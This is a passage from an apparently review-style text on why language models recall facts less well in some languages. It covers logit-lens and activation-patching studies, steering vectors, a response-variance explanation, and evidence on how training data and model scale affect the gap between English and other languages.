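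In these cases the fact reached the middle layers but was lost before the output. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear map, fitted separately for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM. These gains amount to only about 15 per cent of each model's errors, leaving many errors for other causes to explain.

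Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most failures happen earlier. They asked Llama 3.2 3B about ten kinds of fact, such as currencies and religions, and counted all its errors, including those on facts it didn't know in English. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right answer appeared in English at around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3 per cent, the right answer never ranked first in English.

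The difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from the choice of questions. If a model answers correctly in English, it must have stored the fact, so a failure in Chinese is more likely to arise in the late layers. The 78.3 per cent also includes facts that the model hasn't stored in any language. Both studies rely on the logit lens, which would miss an answer that the middle layers represent in a form far from any English word.

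In some of the early failures, however, the model stores the fact but doesn't start the process that would find it. English questions were more likely than others to bring the right answer to the top in the middle layers. They were also more likely to bring up the word for what the question asks, such as "religion" (43 per cent of the time at layer 16, against 33 per cent for other languages).

Lu and colleagues partly repaired both kinds of failure by adding fixed vectors. The first was the average hidden state for translation prompts minus the average for factual questions. With this vector added at layer 21, the model correctly converted 68 per cent of its English answers, up from 40 per cent. The second was an average taken from prompts with five worked examples, added at layer 3 to help the model find the fact. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

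Each vector was the same for every fact and every language, so the part of the problem they fixed does not depend on particular combinations of fact and language. Questions in other languages seem to trigger a general signal too weakly. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked even better, so the model may have made some of the original errors because it didn't recognise the task.

Other studies also find failures at both stages. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that retrieved "London" but failed to convert it to the Spanish "Londres", and reports that training for consistent answers across languages strengthened this conversion. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong answers in the right language from right answers in the wrong language. "Toronto" is clearly the first kind of error.

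Qian and Scherrer tested reading comprehension in Gemma 3 4B with questions the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, but it stayed at about chance when the state came from a different question. The later layers can evidently use an answer the model worked out in another language. But the answers were single letters from A to D, so the model did not have to convert them into the output language, and the failure could only have arisen earlier.

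### Missing knowledge or less certainty

A model may also have equal access to a fact in two languages but answer with less certainty in one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that this explains most of the cross-lingual gap in recent models. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It gave the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi. When asked in Hebrew, it often gave a wrong year, but its answers over many attempts were spread around 1992.

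In their account, the possible answers' scores keep the same order in both languages but lie closer together in one. Suppose the correct answer scores 4 in Hindi and two wrong answers score 2 and 0. The model then answers correctly 87 per cent of the time. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 in Hebrew, it does so 67 per cent of the time. A single attempt is more likely to be wrong in Hebrew, but a majority vote over many attempts would give the correct answer in both languages. If the model instead lacked access to the fact in Hebrew, voting would make it give a wrong answer more consistently.

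Halving the scores is an interaction, because it changes different answers' scores by different amounts. But it scales every score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and a multiple-choice test that mixes languages. Combining the ten answers narrowed the gap between languages in every model. They estimate that about 90 per cent of the Wikipedia questions and 95 per cent of the multiple-choice ones show no difference between languages beyond the variation among the sampled answers.

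These are percentages of all questions, including those that a model answers correctly in both languages or wrongly in both, so they don't mean that uncertainty causes 90 per cent of the gap. For the Wikipedia questions, the estimate also depends on whether averaged text embeddings are similar, and embeddings may not distinguish 1992 from 1986 very well. Guesses that centre on the right year don't necessarily show that the model knows it, since a model might guess the 1990s for many organisations of this kind.

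Still, the result is a good reason not to infer too much from one wrong answer. When the model answers "Toronto" in Chinese, it might strongly favor that answer, or "Ottawa" might have been almost as likely. A noisy conversion in the last layers would produce the same pattern, so this account and the layer-by-layer one can both be true.

### Whether more data and larger models would help

These failures might all come from scarce data and shrink as models grow. There is good evidence that data matters for recalling facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model is more likely to recall a fact in a given language if the fact appears more often in its training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times.

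Zhou and colleagues compared separately trained monolingual models and found that the models' representations of translated texts became steadily more alike as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. English representations were about as similar to those for Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic as to those for languages with far more text, so the shape of these four languages' representations doesn't seem unusual. In multilingual models, their representations can still be separate from those for English. Liu and colleagues studied reasoning models and found that hidden states for Swahili maths problems were more similar to those for other non-English languages than to those for English.

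The evidence is mixed on whether larger models transfer knowledge between languages better. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that they do, with diminishing returns. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages and on English translations of the same questions. To exclude the effect of missing local knowledge, they looked at questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those on mathematics and physics. Larger open models were more accurate, but a regression across all the open models gave no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original languages narrows with size.

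Their averages look more encouraging within each family of models. The table shows accuracy on these questions in English minus accuracy in the original language, in percentage points.

| Model family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27) | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8, 14, 32) | 9.6 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8, 70) | 16.3 | – | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8, 32) | 16.5 | – | 13.0 |
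| Apertus (8, 70) | 9.2 | – | 9.2 |

The gap narrows in four of the five families. A single regression across all five may hide this trend because of differences between them, such as how multilingual their training was.

In the strongest models, the gap has reversed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all did better in the original languages than in English. Flaws in the machine translations into English could explain some of this advantage, since it appeared even on universal subjects such as mathematics and physics. But it was larger for local knowledge that English sources seldom cover, such as folk practices and regional cooking. Gemini's advantage was 11.9 points on local questions and 5.6 on universal ones. Across the four commercial models tested, the two advantages differed by 5 to 8 points.

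Language and meaning seem to interact, because how well a model recalls a fact depends on whether the question is in the language associated with that fact. This effect also appears in models that are not generally weaker outside English. Translation might still explain part of it, because names of local dishes and customs are harder to translate than physics terms.

Models lack some local facts altogether. Romanou and colleagues found that on 13.6 per cent of the questions about particular regions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, the share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Training on more text about these places would probably help, and such failures are weak evidence about how a model separates language from meaning.

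Nobody knows how scale affects the changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Their bilingual models were all the same size and were trained on only about 50 million tokens of English. If the changes occurred because the languages shared limited parameters, they might be smaller in a larger model, but they might not be if the second language really uses the concepts differently.

More data should affect concepts that have no English counterpart differently from facts. A model that learned more about evidentials or honorifics would distinguish uses that English doesn't, so more data could make the mismatch with English clearer instead of removing it. Hsieh and Lian accept that their evidence doesn't settle whether more data would fix the failures they describe. They suggest comparing formal with informal text in English and Mandarin, which both have plenty of each. If models translate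 the informal text worse, as Hsieh and Lian predict, a shortage of data would be a poor explanation.
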